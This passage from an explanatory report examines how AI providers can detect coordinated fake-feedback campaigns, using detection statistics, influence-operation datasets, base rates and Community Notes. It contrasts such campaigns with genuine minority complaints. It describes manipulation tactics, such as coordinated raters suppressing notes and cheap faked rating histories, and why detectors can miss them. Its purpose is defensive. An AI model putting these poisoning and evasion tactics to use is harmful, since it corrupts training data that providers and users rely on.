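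A null model that accounts for more of the timing patterns in honest activity also hides more coordination. The next table shows the results for the 26 influence operations. The honest scores are medians over layers (a layer is one kind of action in one operation) and should be close to 0. The signals are averages over layers, and the last column gives the median F1 of the spectral method on layers with a single kind of action.

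| Null model | Score of honest pairs | Signal of campaign pairs | Layers classed as easy | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 0.055 | 3.43 | 84% | 0.36 |
| Uniform-account | 0.021 | 2.57 | 81% | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | 0.005 | 0.73 | 54% | 0.24 |
| Item-virality | −0.002 | 0.37 | 36% | 0.18 |

The models that describe honest accounts best detect the least coordination. The four models gave the same regime for only 22% of the layers with a single kind of action. None of them accounts for both daily habits and popular items. Iannucci and colleagues suggest a model that does both as future work, but warn that it could miss even more of the real coordination by treating it as normal behavior.

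### Results on 26 influence operations

The researchers examined seven kinds of action, including reposting a post, using a hashtag and sharing a link. Including a combined layer for each operation, they had 199 layers. They classified each layer by calculating the signal from accounts the platform had already identified. A provider looking for an unknown campaign could not do this, so it can use the boundaries to work out what signal it would need, but not to tell which regime it is in.

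They then tried to recover the accounts with their spectral method, which ranks accounts by the weights from the spectral test and returns the top ones. Its median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48 on layers classed as easy, depending on the null model, and at most 0.04 on hard and impossible layers. In case A, the method would have an F1 of 0.48 if it returned 50 accounts and 24 were fake.

The boundaries separate promising cases from poor ones, but even in the easy regime the method missed most of the campaign, with a median recall of 0.34 to 0.38. In case A, that would mean finding 17 to 19 of the 50 accounts. The researchers also gave the method the number of labelled accounts in each layer, which a provider would have to guess.

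The regimes are not strict either. Under the account-activity model, the method did better than chance on 18 of 51 "impossible" layers. One likely reason is that the formulas assume every pair has a score, and missing scores can lower the real boundary. Under the item-virality model, the method did better than chance on 40 of the 100 layers with no measurable signal. Some pairs in those layers probably scored high even though the average did not.

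Iannucci and colleagues' earlier study compared 20 methods on these operations, and the best had a median F1 of 0.39. The spectral method reached 0.62 with reposts and the uniform-account null model. But the same null model gave 0.40 over all single kinds of action, so most of the advantage comes from choosing the right kind. The two evaluations also used the labels differently. The earlier study scored whichever cluster best matched the known accounts, and no provider could identify that cluster in advance.

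### Significant groups that are not the campaign

The researchers checked whether a group was unusually dense by shuffling the scores among the linked pairs and repeating the search 100 times. They found significant structure in more than 90% of the layers under every null model. This included all 16 cases classed as impossible under the two uniform models. The spectral method did not recover the campaign better than chance in any of those 16.

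The shuffle destroys every pattern in the network, including those created by honest people's shared interests. A significant result therefore rules out only a random arrangement of the scores, which few analysts would expect.

The honest groups were often stronger than the campaigns. In the layers that combined all kinds of action, typically 4% to 22% of the returned accounts belonged to the operation, depending on the null model, yet the returned groups had 1.5 to 3.8 times the signal of the real operation. A provider that investigated the densest group first would usually start with honest users.

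### Combining several kinds of evidence

An analyst can lower the boundaries by adding up scores from different kinds of behaviour. Suppose $M$ kinds of evidence are independent, and each has the same signal $\mu$. The sum of a campaign pair's scores averages $M\mu$, while the standard deviation for honest pairs grows only to $\sqrt{M}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{M}$ makes the sum comparable with a single score and leaves a signal of

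$$\frac{M\mu}{\sqrt{M}} = \sqrt{M}\,\mu$$

When $M$ kinds of evidence are combined, each needs only $1/\sqrt{M}$ of the signal it would need alone. With four kinds, such as timing, wording, prompt templates and ratings, the boundaries for 50 accounts among 20,000 fall from 0.49 to 0.25 and from 2.89 to 1.44. Combining the evidence could therefore reveal a campaign that is undetectable in any one kind. In a small simulation with 30 accounts, the signal needed for an exhaustive search fell at close to the predicted rate.

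Real campaigns gained less from combining kinds of action. A pair of accounts typically had a score for only 1.34 of the seven kinds, and different members of an operation took part in different kinds. Adding kinds that carry no signal makes detection worse. If only one of four kinds carries a signal, the sum still averages $\mu$ but has twice the noise, so the signal must be twice as strong to be detected as reliably. With seven kinds, at least three must carry the signal before adding all seven works better than using one of those three alone.

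Combined layers were in the easy regime more often than single layers. When Iannucci and colleagues merged the p-values of each pair with Fisher's method, between 18 and 23 of the 26 operations were easy, depending on the null model. But each of those operations was already easy in at least one single layer. A search that started from the most suspicious accounts and improved the group by swapping members had a median F1 of 0.37 to 0.69 on the easy single layers. Its median F1 on the merged layers was only 0.02 to 0.19, though it had to find nearly the whole operation among more accounts.

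Silva and colleagues saw only modest gains from multiplying p-values across indicators. Multiplying helped most when they judged an account by its closest partner. When they used evidence from all of its partners, multiplying did almost no better than keeping the smallest p-value. For a feedback stream, it seems sensible to test each kind of evidence separately as well as combined, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra tests.

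### What the labels leave out

All these results depend on lists of accounts that a platform had caught. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, assembled the 26 datasets from such lists, for operations ranging from 5 to 3,658 accounts. They also collected about 303,000 control accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates.

Accounts in the operations come with their full history, often covering years, while control accounts have at most 100 posts, usually from a short period. This difference can create a signal even when the accounts behave the same way. Suppose two accounts repost the same message within an hour of each other. If the uniform-account model spreads their activity over a single day, the chance of a match this close is about 8%, and the score is 1.5. If it spreads their activity over five years, the chance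 is about 1 in 22,000, and the score is 3.6, the highest possible for one item. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that this sampling difference partly explains why the simplest null models recovered the operations best.

The lists also over-represent campaigns that are easy to catch. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), which uses similar data from Twitter, explains that the company had suspended the accounts for breaking its rules on platform manipulation. An operation that avoided suspension would not appear on the lists. Twitter had attributed 7,340 accounts to Turkey's governing party, and *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) reports another 7,973 live accounts that the researchers suspected of belonging to Turkish operations. Nobody has confirmed those suspicions, but if they are right, Twitter's list contained fewer than half of the accounts.

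Other errors make detectors look worse than they are. Seckin and colleagues point out that popular hashtags can bring unrelated spammers into the control group. If an operation used a cryptocurrency hashtag, the controls could include accounts that work together to manipulate coin prices. A detector that flagged these accounts would lose precision because they would be counted as false positives, even though they are coordinated. The labels also don't show which accounts worked together. A detector that perfectly identifies one team within a large operation gets low recall, because the label covers every team.

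An AI provider could compile its own list of campaigns from accounts it has banned for manipulating feedback. That list would contain only campaigns that its existing methods could catch, so a new detector could score well on it and still miss every campaign that is harder to detect.

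## Telling a campaign from genuine minority feedback

A detector can catch most fake accounts, clear nearly all honest ones, and still flag mostly honest people. Suppose it catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If there are 50 fake accounts and 19,950 honest ones, it flags 45 fake accounts and about 200 honest ones, so about 82% of the 245 flagged accounts are honest.

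### Why rare campaigns mean low precision

Precision depends on how common fake accounts are, as well as on the detector. If a fraction $\pi$ of accounts are fake, and the detector catches a fraction $r$ of them and flags a fraction $f$ of honest accounts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this formula to 20,000 accounts and a detector that catches 90% of the fake ones.

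| Fake accounts | 5% of honest accounts flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 4% | 31% | 82% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 69% | 96% |
| 200 | 15% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 83% | 98% | over 99% |

To reach 90% precision in case A, the detector could flag at most five honest accounts, a false positive rate of 0.025%. Even confirming such a low rate would be difficult. The detector would flag only one in 4,000 honest accounts on average, so a provider would need to test it on tens of thousands of accounts it knows to be honest.

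The table also assumes that a campaign is under way. If the provider runs the 1% detector every week and case A is the only campaign that year, the detector raises about 10,400 false flags and 45 correct ones, so less than half a percent of the year's flags are correct. Some honest accounts will be flagged more than once.

### Who the false alarms fall on

These calculations use an average error rate, which can hide large differences between groups. In case B, where all 20,000 accounts are honest, suppose a detector flags 45 of the 50 screen-reader users and 155 of the other 19,950 accounts. Its overall false positive rate is 1%, but the rate is 90% for screen-reader users and 0.8% for everyone else.

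Members of a small group often have much in common besides their complaint. They ask about the same few topics and may describe a fault in words they learned from one another. Students at a school for blind people may share an internet address, and people in one region are awake at the same hours. Each of these similarities raises a score in at least one of the detectors described so far. The usual TF-IDF weighting makes the problem worse because it gives rare items more weight. With 20,000 accounts, agreement on an item that 80 accounts used adds 25 times as much to the numerator of the cosine similarity as agreement on an item that 10,000 used.

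Researchers have described the same problem in outlier detection, which looks for data points that differ from most others. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that what an algorithm treats as mainstream behaviour can just be the majority's behaviour. *FairOD* (2020) reports that a minority's outlier scores rose as the majority grew relative to it, so its members looked more suspicious just because they were relatively few. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), a study of facial images, suggests one reason is that a model with limited capacity represents common faces well and rare ones badly, then treats the badly represented faces as anomalies.

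Studies of content moderation offer evidence from real platforms, though they concern posts rather than ratings. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) summarises a 2021 survey by Haimson and colleagues in which Black, trans and conservative users all reported that platforms had removed their posts. The conservative users' posts had typically broken rules on hate speech or misinformation, while Black and trans users more often described posts about their own experiences that had followed the rules. The survey relied on self-reports, but it shows why a provider cannot measure bias just by counting flags per group and has to check how many were correct.

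*Lost in Moderation* (2025) examines automated commercial moderation systems that remove too much harmless speech about some groups and too little hate speech against them. It warns that users who feel unfairly treated may leave a platform. In a feedback stream, their departure would shrink an already small group and make its remaining members look more unusual.

In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants who examined a moderation scenario worried that opaque rules leave queer creators unable to contest a removal or find out what triggered it. Four people are too few to show how often this happens, but the problem would be worse for training data. The owner of a deleted post can at least notice that it is gone, while a user whose rating a provider discards sees the same thumbs-down button as before and has nothing to appeal.

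### Honest groups that look coordinated

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested a detector on groups that coordinate honestly. They collected tweets from ten state-backed campaigns and four ordinary communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers, and a random set of users. They built daily and weekly networks for six kinds of behaviour. Most of the networks connected accounts that did the same thing within a minute, such as posting the same hashtag. The classifier used seven statistics from each network, such as the number of connections, for a total of 42 numbers for each community.

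The classifier's F1 reached 0.98 when its training data covered the same campaigns and communities as the test data. On new campaigns and communities, its precision was only 0.28 to 0.64, depending on the set-up.

Part of that range comes from base rates. With weekly data, precision was 0.60 when a third of the test samples came from campaigns and 0.28 when a ninth did. The classifier also learned from a different number of campaigns in each set-up, but both results imply that it flagged roughly a quarter of the honest samples. If only one community in 100 were a campaign, precision at those error rates would be about 0.03.

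Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook honest activity for a campaign. On three of them, politicians were reacting to an event: Congress to the State of the Union address and the president's declaration of a national emergency, and Parliament to Remembrance Sunday. A bad software update could likewise prompt a wave of honest complaints that looks coordinated. The other seven days had relatively little coordinated activity and no obvious cause, so a calendar of known events would not have prevented most of these errors. The researchers recommend treating coordination as a spectrum, because a yes-or-no label exaggerates the number of accounts involved in disinformation.

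Members of Congress are not a neglected minority. The groups in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) are closer to case B. The researchers took the 10,782 accounts that had retweeted most, the top 1% of users, and compared which tweets they had retweeted. They then raised the similarity threshold step by step and recorded which groups held together.

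The Labour and Conservative communities had a tightly coordinated core and many loosely connected members. Two small groups of activists consisted almost entirely of strongly coordinated accounts. One supported women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose. The other opposed the loan charge, a tax on people who had received their pay as loans. Most of the loan-charge group remained after removing all but the strongest 10% of links. A detector that kept only the strongest links would therefore have picked out people with a specific grievance and missed most party supporters.

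Nizzoli and colleagues also checked whether coordinated accounts were more likely to be automated. Neither an account's score from the bot detector Botometer nor its later suspension by Twitter was closely related to how coordinated it was. They did not verify who ran each account, so some of the apparent activists could have been fake. But both groups had hashtags and public campaigns behind them, which is an obvious way the similarity could have arisen without deception.

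### What control accounts can rule out

An analyst can test whether similarity has an honest explanation by measuring how similar ordinary people with the same interests are. The choice of comparison changed the conclusion about whether governments coordinate their influence operations with one another. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, reported strategic interaction among 13 states, based on how often one state's accounts interacted with another's.

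Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, re-examined the question with control accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. They looked at retweets, replies and five kinds of similarity. For interactions, they scored how suspicious each account's dealings with another country were:

$$\text{suspicion} = \frac{m^2}{t\,P}$$

Here $m$ is the number of replies the account sent to that country's accounts, $t$ is its total number of replies, and $P$ is the number of original posts from the country. The score is the share of the account's replies that go to the country, $m/t$, times the number of replies it sends per original post from the country, $m/P$. An account that sends five of its ten replies to a country whose accounts have published 100 original posts scores $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$. The same five replies would be less suspicious if the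 account had sent 1,000 replies in total, or if the country's accounts had published 10,000 original posts.

The researchers then used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether campaign scores tend to be higher than control scores. Its statistic measures the same thing as ROC-AUC. In 197 tests, they found no statistically significant sign of coordination between states. Accounts from Egypt and the UAE had seemed closely connected to accounts from Qatar, but the control accounts behaved in much the same way (p = 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies).

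This result doesn't prove that the states never cooperated. Pantè and colleagues had controls for only some of the known operations, and they chose the control accounts by hashtag, which may have made the comparison too broad or too narrow. The test also compares whole sets of scores, so it could miss a handful of closely cooperating accounts among thousands of others. The study does show that the earlier evidence of cooperation was too weak, because unrelated people who discuss the same subjects produce similar patterns.

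For case B, the best controls would be screen-reader users who are not on the mailing list. If they also downvote form answers after the update, the 50 complaints look like a normal reaction to the fault. Comparing the 50 complainants with average users would only confirm that they differ. But most providers probably don't know who uses a screen reader, and finding out would mean collecting data about disability. They would also need some idea of which group to look for before they understood the complaint.

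### Comparing the two cases

A piece of evidence helps to distinguish a campaign from an honest group only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. Bayes' theorem expresses this in odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{campaign} \mid E)}{\Pr(\text{honest} \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{campaign})}{\Pr(\text{honest})} \times \frac{\Pr(E \mid \text{campaign})}{\Pr(E \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose one in ten tight groups of downvoters is a campaign, so the odds start at 1 to 9. A sign of coordination multiplies these odds by how many times more common it is in campaigns than in honest groups. If synchronised timing is equally common in both, it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 10%, however small the p-value for synchrony is. If 80% of campaigns share devices but only 10% of honest groups do, finding shared devices multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to 47%. A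 second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 88%.

The next table compares the evidence in cases A and B.

| Evidence | Case A, fake accounts | Case B, screen-reader users | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and timing | 100 extra ratings a day | The same | No |
| Mix of ratings | Approval falls to 53% | The same | No |
| Similarity of ratings | Six downvotes on forms per account | The same | No |
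| Wording | Variations on one complaint | Individual descriptions of one fault, perhaps with some copied text | Weakly |
| Earlier activity | Little, or only cover activity | Usually long and varied | Partly |
| Devices and payments | Often the same across accounts | Usually separate | Partly |
| Complaints from outsiders | None about the supposed fault | Other screen-reader users report it too | Yes, if the provider can find them |
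| A test of the answers | The answers work | A tester with a screen reader finds the fault | Yes, for faults that a tester can reproduce |

The first three rows cover the methods with the most developed statistics, but a campaign and genuine minority feedback look identical in those rows. More data or a better null model would not change that. An account's earlier activity and devices are more useful but not conclusive. Honest people may open new accounts just to report a problem, and an operator can build up normal-looking histories or act through real people's accounts.

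Testing the answers provides the best evidence in the table because the result doesn't depend on who complained or when. It would also let the provider fix the fault. But a test that confirms the fault only shows that the complaint is true. A competitor could use 50 fake accounts to draw attention to a real fault, and that would still be a campaign because it misrepresents how many people are affected. The provider could fix the fault without counting the 50 accounts as separate users.

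Many complaints don't involve a fault that a tester can reproduce. Members of a religious minority might dislike how the assistant describes their customs, while most users find the same answer clear and polite. A tester from outside the group may see nothing wrong with it. The provider then has to rely on evidence about who the users are, which is weaker than a reproduced fault and more intrusive to collect.

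### When disagreement counts as noise

A provider can discard minority feedback without running a campaign detector, because many methods for cleaning preference data treat unusual votes as errors. According to *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are usually noisy. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) argues for removing noisy pairs. In its tests of two filters at removal rates from 10% to 40%, models improved most when the filter removed 20% to 30% of the data.

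That comparison measured the average reward and how often the new model's answers won or tied against others. Because both measures are averages, if a filter removed every preference from 1% of users, the loss to them would barely affect either figure, and the gain from removing real mistakes could easily outweigh that loss. The results therefore support filtering for the typical user but are only weak evidence that it is safe for small groups.

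*Unbiased Alignment* corrects for noise statistically instead of deleting votes. The simplest correction of this kind assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of votes is the reverse of what the voter really preferred. If a share $q$ of recorded votes favours an answer, the estimated true share is

$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose 80% of users prefer a compact table, while 20% prefer plain text because their screen reader cannot handle the table. If the provider assumes that 20% of votes are mistakes, the formula gives $(0.8-0.2)/(1-0.4) = 1$, so everyone appears to prefer the table. This correction would be right if the dissenting votes were mistakes, but the votes alone don't show whether they were. Whether the minority appears in the corrected data therefore depends on the error rate the provider assumes.

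Researchers disagree about how to treat minority preferences. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) treats them as harmful to the training of image generators and presents a method to resist them. The method still performed reasonably well when the researchers reversed up to 30% of the labels. But these reversals were artificial mistakes, and a real minority may have consistent reasons for its choices, so the test doesn't show that a model should ignore a minority.

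To train a reward model for a cultural minority, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead keeps the minority's votes that disagree with a general reward model and discards those that agree. This leaves between a third and a half of the data, and the paper reports data efficiency of 170% to 280%. The votes that another method removes as noise are therefore the most useful data for this one. However, the provider must know which votes come from the minority, and a campaign that posed as that minority would have its votes kept too.

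Filters for ordinary training text involve a similar trade-off. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) acknowledges that removing outliers risks discarding valuable minority data, such as highly technical papers or text in less common languages. Few studies seem to have directly measured how feedback filters affect small groups of chatbot users. A provider could do so by training one model with a known group's ratings and another without them, then comparing how well each serves that group.

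Cleaning methods also assume a normal level of disagreement, which depends on who is rating. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares how different groups judged identical online comments. The probability of asking for a comment's removal was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. It was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual participants and 0.31 for others. Differences this small would rarely make an individual look suspicious, but they would matter more when a provider compares thousands of ratings from one group with a reference distribution based on another.

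### Giving more weight to agreement across groups

One proposed remedy is to give more weight to feedback that comes from people who usually disagree with each other. A campaign whose accounts all behave alike would then have less influence, even if nobody identifies them. The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied the system's March 2022 switch from majority rule to this kind of "bridging" algorithm and report that polarisation decreased.

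Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the calculation. The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The overall average tendency is $\mu$, and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The rater and the note also have positions, $f_u$ and $f_n$, on a single axis of opinion, which the algorithm works out from past ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for their support. The remaining term, $i_n$, is high only when people on both sides rate the note as helpful. The basic rule publishes a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

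#### Manipulation by coordinated raters

Truong and colleagues tested this algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. In one experiment, coordinated raters gave low ratings to helpful notes on one side of the axis and otherwise behaved honestly. When they made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted. Notes on the other side were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their own bias, a share of coordinated raters as low as 5% was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

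The algorithm drops raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. This filter failed against large groups because they changed the decisions themselves, which made their own ratings look accurate. In case A, the fake accounts are only 0.25% of all accounts but about 10% of those that rated the forms topic in those three days. A small campaign can therefore reach the dangerous range by concentrating on one topic.

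Accounts can also fake agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed that accounts can build rating histories that make them seem to disagree with each other, then support the same note. In simulations based on real data from X, fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, mostly for the phone plans that X requires to verify accounts. The estimate leaves out X's additional safeguards.

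Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so the paper includes the defenders' replies. They point out that the formula is only one part of the system. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires several helpful ratings from each side of the axis. An operator who reuses accounts becomes easier to spot over time. A bad note that gets through also attracts new ratings once it is visible, which may get it removed.

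In response to the study, X added another check. It calculates a separate score from ratings it requested from users, and blocks a note if this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings. An operator cannot choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1% of accounts about each note, the operator would need about 100 times as many accounts. Selvam and colleagues prefer this to stricter identity checks, which would exclude honest contributors, or a higher threshold, which would delay good notes. Truong's simulations did not include these safeguards, so the 20% figure applies only to the core algorithm.

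However, the safeguards can mistake genuine minority feedback for a campaign. The 50 screen-reader users rate the same answers alike, so a search for correlated raters would flag them. A random sample of 1% of the 20,000 accounts has a 60% chance of including none of the 50. The sample would then show no sign of the fault, and the real complaints would look like manipulation because they appear only in the full data.

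#### Problems that only one group has

Even without an attack, bridging works badly for a complaint that most people cannot confirm. Suppose 500 users judge the statement "this answer is unreadable", and the 50 screen-reader users agree while the other 450 disagree. To give the method its best chance, assume its axis separates exactly these two groups, with screen-reader users at 0.9 and everyone else at −0.1, so that the average position is zero.

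If all users are equally generous, the line that fits these judgements has a height of 0.1 at the centre of the axis. With the average tendency of 0.17 from Truong's simulations, $i_n$ is $0.1 - 0.17 = -0.07$, far below the threshold of 0.4. To reach the threshold, about 52% of the people without the problem would also have to report it. This calculation leaves out the real algorithm's penalties on extreme values.

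The axis would probably not represent screen-reader use. Selvam and colleagues say the single axis on X usually corresponds to political orientation. Adding more axes could help, but they warn that the algorithm might then look for agreement between people who differ in unimportant ways, such as their taste in humour. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines whether the single axis on X hides a second kind of disagreement and whether the method works equally well across languages.

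Community Notes on X gives some idea of how much a system leaves out when it requires agreement. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that X displays around 10% of notes and that many accurate notes on politically sensitive subjects never reach the threshold. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging can neglect verifiable but contentious claims, and adds that posts in a language with no volunteers get no notes. Many unpublished notes are presumably poor or lack ratings, so the 10% figure doesn't measure wrongful suppression.

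Truong's simulations give a cleaner measure because the researchers knew which notes were helpful. With only honest raters, the algorithm still failed to publish at least 30% of the helpful notes. When raters varied greatly in generosity, it failed to publish more than 80%. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, the figure was only 1.3%. Missing ratings probably cause much of the problem, and chatbot feedback has many of them because users rate only a tiny share of answers.

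Caution makes sense for Community Notes because it attaches public corrections to other people's posts. A provider can accept much weaker support when deciding whether to investigate a fault. Bridging may therefore suit questions on which all users have comparable experience, such as whether an answer about politics is fair, but it is a poor way to decide whether the assistant works for blind people.

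### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

People who worry most about missed campaigns can point out that the damage affects every user, and that very few ratings were enough to cause it in *LLM Hypnosis*. An operator can also pose as a minority, and leniency towards small groups would then give the operator more influence than those groups have. Losing a few honest ratings usually matters little, because other people will report the same fault.

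Those who worry about wrongful removal can answer that the people affected may be the only ones who report the fault. Most users will never encounter the problem in case B, and ratings may be the only way for those who do to influence how the model behaves. Discarding their ratings leaves the fault in place and removes the evidence that it exists. A hostile group could also exploit the filter by flooding the feedback stream with fake copies of a minority's complaints, so that the provider discards the real ones as well. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok* cites research on a similar tactic, in which campaigns of false reports aim to get marginalised creators banned.

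The harm a filter does depends heavily on whether its errors are scattered or concentrated. If the 1% detector in case A flags honest users at random, removing all 245 flagged accounts removes about six of the 600 ordinary ratings on the forms topic and leaves honest users' approval at about 80%. Removing them therefore barely affects the model, even though the detector's precision is only 18%. Closing the accounts of the 200 innocent people as punishment would still be wrong.

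If the detector wrongly flags 45 of the screen-reader users in case B, removing them deletes 270 of the group's 300 downvotes. Approval over the three days then rises from 53% to 76%, close to its normal level, which makes a broken product look as if it works. Deleting the same number of downvotes in case A would repair the data, because those downvotes are fake.

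## Acting on an alarm

Before acting on an alarm, the provider has to consider how likely a campaign is and compare the harm of acting against honest users with the harm of leaving a campaign alone. The result of that comparison is different for a short delay than for a ban.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged group is a campaign. If the provider acts and the group is honest, the mistake costs $C_{fp}$. If the provider does nothing and the group is a campaign, the mistake costs $C_{fn}$. The expected costs are $(1-p)C_{fp}$ for acting and $pC_{fn}$ for doing nothing, so acting is cheaper when

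$$p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

Suppose the provider is considering holding a group's ratings back from the next training run. If the users are honest, holding the ratings back means the model learns from their complaint a little later, which might do 1 unit of harm. If the users are fake, training on their ratings might do 19 units of harm. Holding the ratings back then does less expected harm when the probability that the users are fake is above 1/20, or 5%.

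A wrongful ban might do 38 units of harm, because honest people lose a service they rely on. Failing to ban a campaign might do only 2, since the provider has already withheld the campaign's ratings. The threshold for a ban is therefore a 38/40, or 95%, probability that the activity is a campaign.

These figures are invented, but the difference between a hold and a ban is real, because the provider can release held ratings once an investigation clears the users. In the earlier example, the probability of a campaign rose from 10% to 47% and then to 88% as evidence accumulated, and all three values justify a hold but not a ban.

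Permanently excluding the ratings lies somewhere in between. At 47%, the odds of a campaign are 8 to 9, so exclusion makes sense only if losing an honest group's ratings would do less than 8/9 as much harm as training on fake ones. This is more likely to be true if the group is made up of scattered users than if it is a small group that alone encounters a fault.

Applying the rule requires the probability that an alarm is a campaign. Neither a p-value nor a detector's score is that probability, but a provider can estimate it from its own investigations. If 6 of the last 60 alarms turned out to be campaigns, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 20%.

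The provider also estimates how much harm a mistake would do, and its incentives may distort that estimate. The Integrity Institute warns that coordinated activity can look like healthy growth to a company that watches only its main metrics. A campaign of fake thumbs-up would make a new model look popular, so a team judged by approval ratings has little reason to treat missing the campaign as a serious mistake.

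### From logging to suspension

The next table lists six responses in order of severity, assuming that the detector has found exactly the 50 accounts in each case.

| Response | Case A, fake accounts | Case B, screen-reader users |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | The fake ratings still enter training | The complaints enter training, but nobody looks for the fault |
| Delay training on the topic | The campaign has no effect yet | The complaints wait, and the fault remains |
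| Have people review a sample | Reviewers find variations on one vague complaint | Reviewers find descriptions of a specific fault |
| Cap the group's total weight at 30 votes | Measured approval is 76% instead of 53% | The same |
| Exclude the group's ratings | Approval returns to 80% | Approval returns to 80%, which hides the fault |
| Suspend the accounts | The operator has to get new accounts | Blind users lose the assistant for reporting a fault |

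Logging an alarm takes almost no effort and lets an analyst connect a weak alarm with later ones. The provider can decide which alarms need more than logging by estimating how much the ratings would change the model. AATMF's *Feedback Loop Manipulation*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, recommends estimating the influence of recent feedback on a new reward model and quarantining contributions that combine high influence with low trust. Influence shows which investigations are urgent, but it doesn't distinguish case A from case B.

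A delay should cover all ratings on the topic, not just the suspicious ones. If the provider holds back only the 300 downvotes in case B, it still trains on 480 thumbs-up, many of them for answers in the format that screen readers cannot handle, and the model learns to keep using that format. Holding all 900 ratings avoids this. At Cursor's fastest schedule of one version every five hours, a three-day delay means about 14 versions without new feedback on forms. The delay also needs an end date, because never reviewing the ratings has the same effect as deleting them.

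Twenty randomly sampled conversations from different accounts are often enough for human reviewers to learn what to test. If only 30% of the screen-reader users' conversations describe the fault, the chance that none of the 20 describes it is 0.08%.

A cap is useful when the review is inconclusive. With a limit of 30 votes, each of the 300 downvotes counts as a tenth of a vote, so the complaint stays in the data without dominating it. But an operator who can make the 50 accounts look like five separate groups gets five caps, and approval falls to 64%. According to Digital Trends, Valve, which runs the computer game store Steam, used a similar idea when it reduced the influence of users who rate unusually large numbers of reviews.

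Some general-purpose defences also reduce the weight of suspicious votes, but they can harm honest users more than a cap does. AATMF recommends robust aggregation, such as taking the median, and giving trusted accounts more weight. But 53% of the thumbs ratings are positive, so the median would be a thumbs-up and the complaint would disappear. Basing trust on account age would discount votes from people who signed up to report a problem.

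AATMF also suggests planting comparisons with a known right answer and filtering out groups that keep getting them wrong. In case B, screen-reader users might honestly reject the "right" answer because it has the fault they are complaining about.

Suspending accounts requires evidence of misrepresentation, such as one person paying for all the accounts and writing from them. Even then, the account holder may not be responsible. Malicious browser extensions caused the activity in most of the groups that Facebook staff investigated in the CopyCatch study, so suspending those accounts would have punished the victims.

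### Checking whether the complaint is true

An AI provider can check a complaint by running the same prompts again, which a review site usually cannot do. In the running example, it could take 40 of the downvoted prompts, at most one per account, and have both the old and the new model answer them. Independent raters would then choose the better answer in each pair, with the two answers shown in random order and the models' names hidden.

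If the update changed nothing that matters, the raters should prefer the old model about half the time. They would prefer it in 30 of the 40 pairs by chance only 0.1% of the time. In case B, however, raters who read the answers on a screen would probably see no difference. The test works there only if the raters use screen readers, so the provider has to read the users' comments before choosing raters.

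Comparing the two models reveals only faults that came with the update. If users are complaining about an older fault, both models will do equally badly, so the raters should also judge whether each answer is usable. The operator in case A could have chosen prompts that the assistant handles poorly. To check for this, the provider can run another 40 prompts from other people who asked about forms. A fault that appears only with the suspicious prompts may have little effect on anyone else, although honest users with unusual needs also write unusual prompts.

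Valve, by contrast, says it is not in a position to verify users' statements and doesn't moderate reviews for accuracy, according to HotHardware's *Steam Under Fire As Game Devs Report Rising Hate Speech*, which draws on a report in The Guardian. But Valve has recently made some complaints easier to assess. GamingOnLinux's *You can now attach hardware details to Steam reviews* (2026) reports that reviewers can attach their computer's specifications, and that players can let Steam collect anonymous data on how smoothly games run on each kind of hardware.

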